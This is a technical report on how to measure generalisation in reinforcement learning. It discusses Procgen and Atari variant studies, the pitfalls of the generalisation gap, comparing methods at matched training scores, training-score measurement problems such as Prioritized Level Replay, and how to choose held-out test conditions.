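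The Procgen study trained PPO on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels per game, with four training seeds for each. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels, so CoinRun's overfitting was clearly not a special case. CoinRun was unusual in that Nature-CNN had learned it fairly well. On Procgen as a whole, Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, while wider versions of IMPALA-CNN did best on both training and new levels. On most of these games, the training score alone would have shown that the smaller Nature-CNN was worse.

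Repeating the full experiment for every new method would take a lot of computing time. Training for the standard 200 million steps takes about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor, so training on all 16 games takes about 384 hours for one training-set size and one seed. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended training on 500 levels only, which is near the point where generalisation begins to appear. For a faster version with easier levels, they recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours per game. They warned that some games show a small gap between training and test scores at 500 levels only because agents do badly on the training levels too.

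In supervised learning, a program's score on its training data usually falls as the data grow, because there is more to fit. In many Procgen games, the training score fell at first as the number of training levels grew, then rose again. OpenAI's researchers had already seen the same pattern in agents trained for 2 billion steps on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun in which the agent has to explore large levels and collect several coins.

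| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 100 levels, the agent can replay each one so often that memorising them works well. With 1,600 levels, it gets a sixteenth as much practice on each, so memorising helps less, while its general skills are still weak. With more levels still, the agent has to learn skills that work across many levels, and these also help on the training levels. Both research teams explain the rise by an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on the easy levels in a large set prepares it for the harder ones. This seems plausible, but the scores also partly reflect learning speed. Agents with unlimited levels needed about 6 billion steps to finish learning and then scored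 about 20, so the table shows their scores only a third of the way through training.

In the first and fifth rows, the same method scores almost the same in training (14.0 and 13.8) but very differently on new levels (2.2 and 13.8).

### Playing the same levels in the same order

Unlike CoinRun, each Atari game usually starts from the same place and goes through the same stages. To test how this affects agents, Cobbe and colleagues rebuilt the Procgen games to work similarly. Every training episode started on the same first level, and an agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed sequence. The episode ended at the first failure. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got beyond the twentieth level.

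In most games, the training curves looked like steady progress, and the agents became competent on the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, leaving the games otherwise unchanged. Scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The scoring does exaggerate the difference. Suppose a policy clears each unfamiliar level with probability $p$, independently of the others. On average it completes

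$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

levels before its first failure, which is 19 levels if $p$ is 0.95 but only 1 if $p$ is 0.5. A policy that could manage half of all new levels would thus look hopeless beside its own training record of 15 or 20. The collapse is good evidence that progress through a fixed sequence tells us little about general skill. It is a poor measure of how much skill is missing, and the ordinary tests on 500 levels are better for that.

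### What an agent can memorise

Zhang and colleagues, whose mazes gave the clearest tie between two network types, also tested how much an agent could memorise when there was nothing general to learn. For each training maze, they randomly decided whether an object would be good or bad, and kept that choice whenever the same maze came up again. An object's appearance therefore gave no hint of its value, so an agent could score well only by recognising the maze and remembering what was good in it.

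The agents managed this surprisingly well. After training on 1,000 such mazes, both network types averaged 2.0 out of a possible 2.1 on them. Even with 10,000 training mazes they reached 1.2 to 1.3, whereas an untrained agent would score below zero. On new mazes, the trained agents also scored below zero, inevitably, because nothing they had learned applied there.

A network that can memorise a lot can still learn a rule when there is one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a bigger convolutional network, which memorised the 10,000 arbitrary mazes better than the perceptron (1.6 against 1.3). After training on 1,000 regular mazes, it also did better than the perceptron on new ones (2.0 against 1.6).

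Sticky actions and random starting positions were poor at preventing overfitting as well as detecting it. When Zhang and colleagues used them throughout training, scores on new mazes improved a little, but the agents could still learn arbitrary rewards almost perfectly. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where random actions raised the score on new levels, because random actions can improve generalisation without making memorisation impossible. Random actions also helped when Witty and colleagues trained agents on Amidar. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in all of their altered versions of the game as one that trained normally.

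### Changing an Atari game after training

Most Atari games have no generator that can produce new levels, so researchers have to change the games themselves. The first changes came from the original cartridges, as 48 of the games in the Arcade Learning Environment have alternative modes or difficulty settings that their makers added for human players. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on the other versions without further training. They also tried DQN with both dropout and an L2 penalty.

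The results for Freeway, the road-crossing game, are the clearest. The last column gives the score for pressing only the button that works best, which in this game should be "up".

| Freeway version | Plain DQN | Regularised DQN | One button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, used in training | 31.4 | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| More and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
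| More and faster traffic, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Plain DQN beats the regularised agent only in the training version, so a researcher who looked only at the training score would have chosen the wrong method for every altered version. But the regularised agent may have learned little about crossing roads, since in heavy traffic it barely beat an agent that holds down one button. Only the version with changing speeds is good evidence of a skill that carries over, and there an agent trained from scratch scored 29.9, well above both agents. Farebrother and colleagues had also chosen the regularisation strength on Freeway while looking at two of the altered versions, which favours the regularised agent.

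Regularisation had mixed results in the other games, so the reversal in Freeway can't be assumed to be typical. In all three altered versions of Space Invaders, regularisation raised the average score, but the regularised runs varied by more than the improvement. In Breakout, it lowered the score from 72.5 to 34.1 in the default version and from 43.4 to 31.0 in an altered version where the bricks are invisible until the ball hits them.

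Farebrother and colleagues also saved a copy of each network every 500,000 frames and tested all the copies. In the two Freeway versions with heavy traffic, plain DQN's score rose and then fell as the agent fitted the default traffic more closely. With regularisation, the score kept rising for most of training. Witty and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in Amidar, where agents with less training did slightly better in altered games. Both results are evidence against training until the training score stops improving.

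Witty and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on each altered version of the game to check whether the changes had just made it harder. An agent that always started with some line segments filled in earned 77% of the normal reward, and one that started from random positions earned 90%. Neither change had made the game much harder, so the original agent's near-total failure had to come from what it had learned. With some enemies removed, however, even an agent trained on that version earned only 14% of the normal reward, so a low score there is hard to interpret.

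### Easier games and worse scores

Cartridge modes offer only the changes that the games' makers included. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and the set had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games by the time Blüml and colleagues used it in 2025. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations work by overwriting the emulator's memory while the game runs. For instance, the program freezes the opponent's paddle in Pong by repeatedly resetting it to its previous position.

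Blüml and colleagues had roughly 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original game for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Players scored higher on the variation in 13 of the games, usually by a lot. They scored slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. IMPALA, the best of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score on the variation in 10 of the same 15 games, and the other ordinary agents did worse.

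The researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do as well as before or better, so the contrast between people and agents in those 15 games, though real, is probably larger than it would be across all possible changes. In the separate results on 17 games, which don't depend on the human study, every type of agent also did worse. The choice of learning algorithm mattered less than the choice of network or how the agent represents the screen. Results from different networks in CoinRun had suggested something similar.

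In the newest work from the same laboratory, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. PPO can train for 100 million steps in under an hour, and researchers can edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* was mostly limited to switching off game elements, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs up to rescue her joey. *JAXtari* can also move Kangaroo's ladders.

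Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 unmodified games, with three training seeds each, and tested it on modified versions. Scores fell in most cases, even when the change made the game easier or only swapped the pictures of objects. The researchers also don't expect a policy trained in the original emulator to work in their copy of the same game, since tiny differences in timing or random numbers may be enough to make it fail.

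Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications change the goal itself, for example by turning bonus items into penalties. A policy that keeps collecting those items fails because it learned the old rules well, and it can't fairly be expected to do otherwise in a zero-shot test. They therefore want results reported separately for changes in appearance, object movement, rewards and difficulty. Their agents trained for only 10 million steps per game, so the results provide little evidence about whether longer training would help or hurt.

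Such deliberate changes can expose failures that no number of ordinary procedurally generated levels would reveal. CoinRun's generator always places the coin at the far end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the right regardless of where the coin is.

### Procgen in 2026

Researchers still use Procgen much as its makers proposed. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests on the unlimited levels after those. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the harder version with 500 levels, and reports that a penalty on overly complex functions improved results on new levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot and sped up learning in Jumper.

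Overfitting to a small training set is still a problem outside video games. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on a few simulated robot-control environments that differed in their physics. It did well on those and much worse on unseen ones. Their method adjusts the training reward function until the resulting policy scores well on a second set of validation environments. Because the validation scores guide this adjustment, they test the method on a third set. The method beat plain PPO there and did about as well as an agent trained on the first two sets together.

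*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared agents trained on Procgen games with a policy that presses buttons at random. Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight games for 8 million steps, and on three of the games for 25 million. In Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem, the agents averaged 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps and random play averaged 3.15, a difference well within chance. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, nearly double the 3.54 of random play there, but didn't improve their score on new levels.

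Keshari also found that the score can depend heavily on how the tester chooses actions from the policy. The tester can sample actions according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. The low Miner score may arise because an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating a useless move, which a little randomness would interrupt. Keshari ruled out a simpler explanation, that the policy was splitting its probability among buttons with the same effect, because merging these buttons still left the score below that of random play.

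These agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended amount for easy levels. With more training, a policy tends to favour one action more strongly, and the two rules for choosing actions then give similar results. Papers should still state which rule they used, which is rarely made explicit even in the code. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen studies. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled PPO-style agents' actions, nine of them without an explicit setting in the test code. Six of them also reported a running average taken during training, so their test scores describe a数 series of policies rather than the final one.

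## How should test scores be set against training scores?

The simplest way to combine a training score and a test score is to subtract one from the other, which gives the generalisation gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

Kirk and colleagues define it this way for reinforcement learning. (In supervised learning the subtraction runs the other way, because programs there try to keep an error low, not a return high.) A policy that has merely memorised its training levels will have a large gap. But a small gap can have several causes, and some of them are bad news. The following scores come from the Procgen tables of Jiang and colleagues:

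| Game | Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | PPO | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Bigfish | EDE | 27.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
| Miner | PPO | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| Miner | EDE | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Maze | PPO | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Maze | IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

In Bigfish, the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. EDE scores six times as much as PPO on new levels, but the two methods' gaps between training and test scores differ by only 0.1, so ranking them by gap would make them look tied.

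In Miner, EDE has a tiny gap between training and test scores because it fails on both sets of levels. Its scores are no better than the 1.17 points that Keshari measured for a random policy on new levels. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a random policy has no gap because it has learned nothing from its training levels.

The Maze scores are easier to misread. IDAAC and PPO score practically the same on new levels, but IDAAC's gap between training and test scores is less than a quarter of PPO's because IDAAC did worse on the training levels. Judged by the gap alone, IDAAC would seem to generalise much better.

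A little algebra separates these cases. For any two methods A and B,

$$R_{\text{test}}(A) - R_{\text{test}}(B) = \big[R_{\text{train}}(A) - R_{\text{train}}(B)\big] - \big[\text{Gap}(A) - \text{Gap}(B)\big].$$

EDE leads PPO by 18.4 points on new Bigfish levels, with 18.3 points coming from a higher training score and 0.1 from a smaller gap. In Climber, where PPG and IDAAC tied on the training levels, all of IDAAC's 5.5-point lead comes from its smaller gap. In Maze, IDAAC gains 2.8 points from its smaller gap but loses 2.7 from its lower training score. Kirk and colleagues observe that the aim of most reinforcement-learning research is to raise the training score, with the implicit assumption that the gap will stay the same. The aim of research on generalisation is usually to shrink the gap, sometimes by methods that also lower the training score.

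The gap can also be negative. In StarPilot, a shooting game, EDE averages 46.9 on the training levels and 49.6 on new ones. The 200 training levels may be slightly harder than average, or the difference may be chance, so the higher test score doesn't mean EDE has learned new levels better than old ones.

Dividing the test score by the training score, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives a percentage that depends on where the game's scale starts. On Bigfish, PPO keeps 40% of its training score on new levels and EDE keeps 80%, which seems closer to the truth than the subtraction. But if every episode gave 10 extra points, PPO would keep 71% and EDE 86%, although neither would play any differently. Some games have negative returns, which make the percentages meaningless.

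Kirk and colleagues recommend putting the test score first and reporting the gap between training and test scores as a supplement. They say the gap can break a tie between methods with similar test scores, and can matter to someone who needs assurance about performance after deployment more than a high average. Suppose method A has a higher test score than method B but also a much larger gap. In a new setting, B's training score would be a better guide to B's performance in use than A's would be to A's. This assumes that a method's gap carries over from one environment to another, which it often doesn't. For example, PPG's gap is 0.8 in Leaper and 7.4 in Climber.

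### Normalised scores

Papers often combine games by expressing each score as a percentage of PPO's score. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the paper that introduced IDAAC. Averaged over all 16 Procgen games and ten runs, the results were:

| Method | Training levels, % of PPO | New levels, % of PPO |
|---|---|---|
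| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG leads by 12 points on the training levels but trails by about the same margin on new ones, with a spread of about 6 points between runs. This reversal holds for the average over a whole benchmark, unlike the one in Freeway.

These percentages can't be subtracted to get a generalisation gap, because each is relative to PPO's score on the same set of levels. PPO gets 100% in both columns by definition, however large its gap. IDAAC's percentage is higher on new levels than on training levels only because PPO does so much worse on new levels. The averages also give a lot of weight to games where PPO does badly. IDAAC scores five times as much as PPO on new Bigfish levels and about four and a half times as much in Plunder, so those two games affect its average far more than CoinRun, where it is only 9% ahead.

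### Plotting one score against the other

A scatter plot shows both scores for each training run, with the training score on the horizontal axis and the test score on the vertical axis. The two scores are equal on the diagonal, and a point's vertical distance below the diagonal is the run's gap. Points with the same gap lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, so PPO and EDE can have equal gaps in Bigfish and still be far apart on the plot.

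If one point lies directly above another, the two policies did equally well in training and the higher one did better on the test. Here are the coordinates for seven methods in two Procgen games, from the same tables. Mixreg and UCB-DrAC are versions of PPO that alter or blend the images the agent learns from, and DAAC is IDAAC without its final component.

| Method | Plunder, training | Plunder, new | Climber, training | Climber, new |
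|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Mixreg | 6.2 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| UCB-DrAC | 10.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| PPG | 16.4 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| DAAC | 22.5 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| IDAAC | 24.6 | 23.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| EDE | 8.2 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

In Plunder, the six methods based on PPO lie close to a straight line just below the diagonal. IDAAC is one of them, and its test score is more than four times PPO's because it learned the game better, which raised its scores on new levels and training levels by about the same amount. EDE falls below the line. It gets 4.9 points on new levels, while a method on the line with the same training score would get about 7.

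In Climber, four methods have training scores between 10.0 and 10.2, but their test scores range from 2.8 to 8.3. On a plot with training score on the horizontal axis and test score on the vertical, the methods differ almost entirely in height.

To put a number on this, a researcher can fit a curve $f$ to the points of a baseline method, so that $f(x)$ is the test score to expect at a training score of $x$, and then calculate

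$$R_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - f\big(R_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{new}})\big)$$

for the new method. If the result is close to zero, the new method does no better on new levels than the baseline would with the same training score. A positive result means that it has gained something that the training score doesn't reflect.

The baseline's points can come from separate runs or from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during one run. Checkpoints take less compute and show how the relationship changes during training. But checkpoints from one run all come from the same agent, so they don't replace repeated runs.

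### Why a method can leave the trend

Anything that helps an agent learn the game, such as a better learning rate or more training, tends to move it along the trend. To move an agent off the trend, a method has to change what the policy relies on, so that an agent with the same training score does better or worse on new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus designed IDAAC with such a change in mind. PPO learns a policy and a value function, which estimates the return still to come, and usually one network produces both. They illustrate the problem with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that start with the same scene in different colours. The right move in both is to go right, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal is worth 10 points and later rewards count for less, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the two openings would be worth about 7.9 and 6.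 The network can predict this difference from the opening scene only by recognising the level, for instance by its black or blue background. If the policy shares the network, it may come to depend on the background too.

DAAC gives the value function its own network. The policy network instead predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do. The advantage depends less on the length of the level than the value does. IDAAC also trains the policy network so that its internal features can't be used to tell which of two observations came earlier in the episode.

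In support of this account, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger errors in their value estimates did better on new levels. This is weak evidence, because training on more levels both makes values harder to predict and improves generalisation, and either effect could occur without the other. Their tests of altered versions of DAAC are more direct. In four games, versions whose policy network still learned from value predictions did worse than DAAC on both new levels and training levels, so part of DAAC's advantage on new levels follows the trend between training and test scores.

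### Comparing at the same training score

Finished agents rarely have equal training scores, so a matched comparison usually needs checkpoints. The researcher saves copies of both methods throughout training, finds a pair with the same training score, and compares their test scores. Suppose two methods learn the platform game as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Training steps | A, training | A, new levels | B, training | B, new levels |
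|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 million | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 15 million | 9.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 million | 9.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

At a training score of 8.0, B scores 7.2 on new levels and A scores 6.0. B also does better on new levels at a training score of 6.0. After 10 million steps, however, A leads by 6.0 to 5.5, so someone limited to 10 million steps should use A. Jiang and colleagues also compare methods after equal amounts of training, and say that a method generalises better if it gets a higher test return from the same number of interactions with the training levels. This comparison is the right one for a user who can train for only a fixed number of steps. Matching by training score is better for finding out where an advantage comes from.

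Matching agents on training score can mislead because that score is a result of the method. If a method's only benefit is that it learns the game better, matching removes that benefit from the comparison. In Plunder, PPO finishes with a training score of 6.1 and IDAAC with 24.6. Matching them would mean comparing the finished PPO agent with an IDAAC agent from early in its training. That IDAAC agent would also have had less time to memorise its levels, which may make its generalisation look better than it is. Sometimes no match exists, as in Miner, where EDE's training score never comes close to PPO's final score.

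Equal averages can also hide different skills. A policy that always reaches the coin on half of the training levels and never on the rest has a training score of 5, and so does a policy that reaches it half the time on every level. There is little reason to expect the two to score the same on new levels. Plotting the training scores level by level would show how they differ.

If a researcher picks the checkpoint whose training score is highest, or closest to some target, part of that score is luck. The researcher can correct for this by using one batch of episodes to pick the checkpoint and a fresh batch to score it.

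### Do better training scores go with better test scores?

Training and test scores need to be compared because they often don't rise together, as Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in five MuJoCo environments. In three, a simulated robot has to walk, hop or run, and in the other two a cart has to balance a single or a double pendulum. For each method, they trained 12 policies with different training seeds and averaged scores over 20 test episodes for every test condition.

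The tests disturbed the agents in four ways. Two added random noise, one to the agent's observations and one to its actions. The third changed physical properties such as mass, friction or wind at every time step, which Zhao and colleagues call environment noise. The fourth changed such properties only at the start of an episode. In this report's terms, only the fourth test uses new levels, and the other three add chance events within an episode.

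Each kind of disturbance came in several strengths, and the robustness score adds up the returns at all of them:

$$\text{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma \, R_{\sigma_n}(\pi),$$

where $R_{\sigma_n}(\pi)$ is the average return at strength $\sigma_n$ and $\Delta\sigma$ is the step between strengths. (AUC stands for "area under the curve".) Zhao and colleagues then correlated this score with the training return across seven variants of PPO, which differed in such things as network size and the use of an entropy bonus.

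| Environment | Observation noise | Action noise | Environment noise | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Pendulum | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pendulum | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the twenty correlations are negative, so the variants with the best training returns tended to be the least robust. Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a method by its training return will often get the least robust one.

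I would not lean on any single number in the table.

 With seven points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level, and only three of the twenty are. Nor are the entries independent, since each row uses the same seven training returns. The consistent sign is still hard to dismiss. One of the simplest comparisons points the same way: PPO with 16 units per layer had a higher average robustness score than PPO with 64 in all twenty combinations of environment and disturbance, although many of the differences were small. (In CoinRun the bigger network did better on new levels.)

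Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found in many Procgen games, where training and test rankings agreed closely. In those games, the points lay near a line with a slope of 1, as in Plunder.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so most of what helps on one set should help on the other. The robots were trained without the disturbances, and a gait tuned to undisturbed conditions may score slightly higher in training but fall sooner in a test.

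The methods had also learned their tasks to different degrees. Jiang and colleagues note that even the best Procgen training scores are far below the theoretical maximum. When some methods have barely learned a game and others play it well, that difference in skill largely determines both training and test scores. PPO already does well on the standard robot tasks, so the remaining differences in training return may depend more on how closely a policy fits the training conditions. A single run can show both patterns. Zhao and colleagues saw training return and robustness rise together at first in Walker, but robustness began to fall as training continued. Farebrother and colleagues found a similar pattern across checkpoints in Freeway.

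The correlation between training and test scores also depends on which methods are compared. Zhao and colleagues included variants because they might improve robustness, and such techniques often reduce training return, so a collection like that will tend to produce a negative correlation. The Procgen methods were all compared on a benchmark where much of the difficulty is in learning the game at all. Neither result can be assumed to hold elsewhere, so a researcher with a new environment has to measure the relationship there.

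### Measuring the training score again

Both sets of correlations depend on training scores that may not measure what they appear to. The clearest example is in StarPilot, where Jiang and colleagues' tables show a method called PLR scoring 2.6 points on the training levels and 27.9 on new ones. Taken at face value, these scores mean that PLR's agents played unfamiliar levels well but could hardly play the ones they had trained on.

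PLR comes from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*. (This is Minqi Jiang. Yiding Jiang led the work on EDE.) It leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes only which training level comes next. After each episode, it records how far the agent's value estimates were from the returns it actually got. Large errors suggest that there is still something to learn, so PLR ranks the levels by error and draws level $l$ with probability

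$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\big(1/\text{rank}(l)\big)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j \big(1/\text{rank}(j)\big)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\, P_C(l),$$

where $P_C$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. In the main Procgen experiments, both $\beta$ and $\rho$ were 0.1. The exponent is then 10, which gives the second-ranked level only $1/2^{10}$, about a thousandth, of the top level's weight. Once the agent has seen every training level, about 90% of its episodes therefore take place on whichever level has the largest error at that moment.

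An average over those episodes is a poor measure of how well the agent plays its training levels. Suppose an agent has mastered 190 of 200 levels in the platform game and reaches the coin half the time on the other ten. Its true training score is 9.75. If 90% of its episodes take place on the ten hard levels, the recorded average is 5.5. If its test score is 9, the gap would appear to be −3.5 when it is really 0.75.

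This probably explains the figure of 2.6, though none of the papers confirms it. Yiding Jiang's team suggests that PLR is designed to reduce training performance, but Minqi Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel report that PLR had the highest average training return of all the single methods they tested. Raileanu and Fergus, whose tables the EDE paper adapted, put PLR's overall training score at 106.7% of PPO's, but the listed scores for individual games average only 71%, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same measurement.

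One unusual method can change a correlation calculated across seven methods. In Ninja, the rank correlation between the rounded training and test scores is about −0.07 with PLR included and 0.55 without it. In Plunder, it is 0.79 with PLR and 1 without it.

Researchers should measure the training score in the same way as the test score. This means freezing the network, sampling training levels uniformly and running enough episodes for a stable average. They should use the same rule for choosing actions on both sets of levels, and switch off any noise or image alterations used only for learning. An average recorded during training can differ from this score because it mixes results from the final policy with those from earlier ones, may favour some levels, and includes any random actions the agent took to explore.

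The robot experiments allow a partial check of how much this matters. For PPO in Walker, Zhao and colleagues list returns from both training and separate tests under the same conditions, with noise and physics changes at strength 0.2.

| Condition in training and test | Recorded in training | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3,129 | 3,679 to 3,756 |
| Observation noise | 1,424 | 3,036 |
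| Action noise | 2,695 | 3,044 |
| Environment noise | 3,261 | 3,225 |
| Changed physics | 2,445 | 2,985 |

In four of the five rows, the test return is higher than the training return, by 18% to 20% without disturbance and by more than 100% with observation noise. Generalisation can't explain this, because the training and test conditions are the same. Exploration is a likely cause, since PPO adds randomness to a robot's movements during training. The training averages may also include earlier, weaker policies. Zhao and colleagues give no reason. The row for environment noise doesn't fit either explanation, because those agents also explored but scored no higher in the test.

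If the correlations use training returns recorded while the agents were exploring, they could look more negative than they are. An entropy bonus keeps a policy's actions more random, which would lower its recorded training return and might also teach it to recover from disturbances. In Walker, PPO with an entropy bonus scored 2,844 for robustness under action noise, against 846 for plain PPO. Remeasuring all seven variants with frozen policies and no exploration would show how much of the negative correlation is real.

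### An agent trained on the test conditions

Even a carefully measured gap can partly reflect a harder test. Witty and colleagues checked for this in Amidar by training new agents on the altered games, and the score of such a directly trained agent can serve as a second yardstick. (Research on language models has a related measure, the Oracle Performance Gap.) If $\pi_{\text{direct}}$ is that agent's policy, then

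$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \big[R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{direct}})\big] + \big[R_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{direct}}) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket estimates how much harder the test is, and the second estimates how much the policy loses by not training on it. In Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway experiment, plain DQN fell from 31.4 to 15.8 points when some cars changed speed, while an agent trained directly on the changed game scored 29.9. Of the 15.6-point drop, only 1.5 points reflect a harder game, and the other 14.1 reflect a failure to generalise.

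Agents trained in other conditions can outscore an agent trained directly in the test conditions, so the directly trained agent's score is not an upper limit. In Walker, training with action noise of strength 0.2 raised the average return in a test with the same noise from 2,096 to 3,044. Training with changed physics did not help in the matching test, where agents trained on varied robots averaged 2,985 and agents trained only on the standard robot averaged 3,229. Returns varied enough between policies that this difference could be chance.

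Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found much firmer examples in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, named after the idea that a beginner might learn tennis strokes faster indoors than in the wind. The team built 60 small grid variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and listed every state each game could reach and the probability of moving from one to another. To make a noisy variant, they added a random number to each probability and rescaled the results to total 1. The game could then occasionally jump to a state that the normal rules would never allow.

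Researchers compared agents trained in a noise-free game with agents trained in a noisy version, and tested both in the noisy version. Most of the agents used Q-learning or the related method SARSA, with tables instead of neural networks. Each result averages 500 agents that trained for 1,000 episodes. In many of the variants, the agents trained without noise did better. Training in a different environment from the test also helped in some variants without added noise. For example, in a Pac-Man game whose ghosts could teleport, agents that had trained against ordinary ghosts did better than agents that had trained against teleporting ones. With 500 agents per result, even small differences are statistically significant, so these are unlikely to be due to chance.

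The noise-free agents didn't always win. Bono and colleagues compared the combinations of state and action that each kind of agent had tried. Where the directly trained agents won, the two kinds had tended to explore different parts of the game, so the noise-free agents had presumably missed things they needed in the test. Bono and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agents' lead. As they define these quantities, a positive correlation would mean that the lead tended to grow as exploration differed more, which is the opposite pattern, so the sign may be wrong. Either way, similar exploration can explain why the noise-free agents don't do worse than the directly trained ones, but it doesn't explain their lead.

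A plausible reason is that noise makes each episode less informative. No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the directly trained agents must have fallen short of it, even though their scores had levelled off by the end of training. Bono and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning, where they ran only a supplementary experiment with DQN.

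A policy can therefore match the directly trained agent and still score far below the best possible. The report should give the direct agent's training budget alongside its score. It is also worth training a second direct agent, starting from a copy of the policy under test and continuing in the test conditions, and comparing the policy with whichever of the two scores higher.

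## Which conditions should be held out?

The right levels to hold out depend on what the researcher wants to claim. Here are some claims a team might make about the platform game, each with a split that would test it.

| Claim | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can play levels it has never seen | Randomly chosen levels | Other randomly chosen levels |
| The policy can clear wider gaps than it practised on | Gaps of up to 4 tiles | Gaps of 5 and 6 tiles |
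| The policy can combine skills it learned separately | Icy levels with normal gravity, dry levels with low gravity | Icy levels with low gravity |
| The policy heads for the coin | Coin always at the far end | Coin anywhere in the level |
| The method suits platform games in general | Settings tuned on a few platform games | Other platform games, with a new policy trained on each |

A policy that passes one of these tests may fail another, so the team should decide which claim to test before it chooses the levels. Otherwise it can narrow the claim afterwards to fit whichever test went well.

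The claim also determines the unit to hold out. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy that diagnoses and treats patients, where each patient is in effect a level. Testing a claim that the policy works for new patients requires holding out every visit by the test patients. A random split of hospital visits would put many of the same people in both the training and test sets.

### Levels that come from a seed

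Some generators take nothing but a level seed. The researcher can't ask for a wide gap or a slippery floor, so the only real choice is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- The agent trains on one level and faces the full range in the test. They found no benchmark that does this with purely generated levels, probably because it is too hard.
- The agent trains on a small set of levels and again faces the full range. Procgen works this way. "Small" means small enough to overfit, which varies from game to game.
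- The agent trains on everything the generator can make, except for some randomly chosen levels kept for the test.

Holding out a few levels from an otherwise unlimited supply is a weak test. Some researchers think it shows little more than that the agent hasn't memorised its training levels. They still think it should be the standard protocol for all of reinforcement learning, because it matches more real uses than testing on the training environment does.

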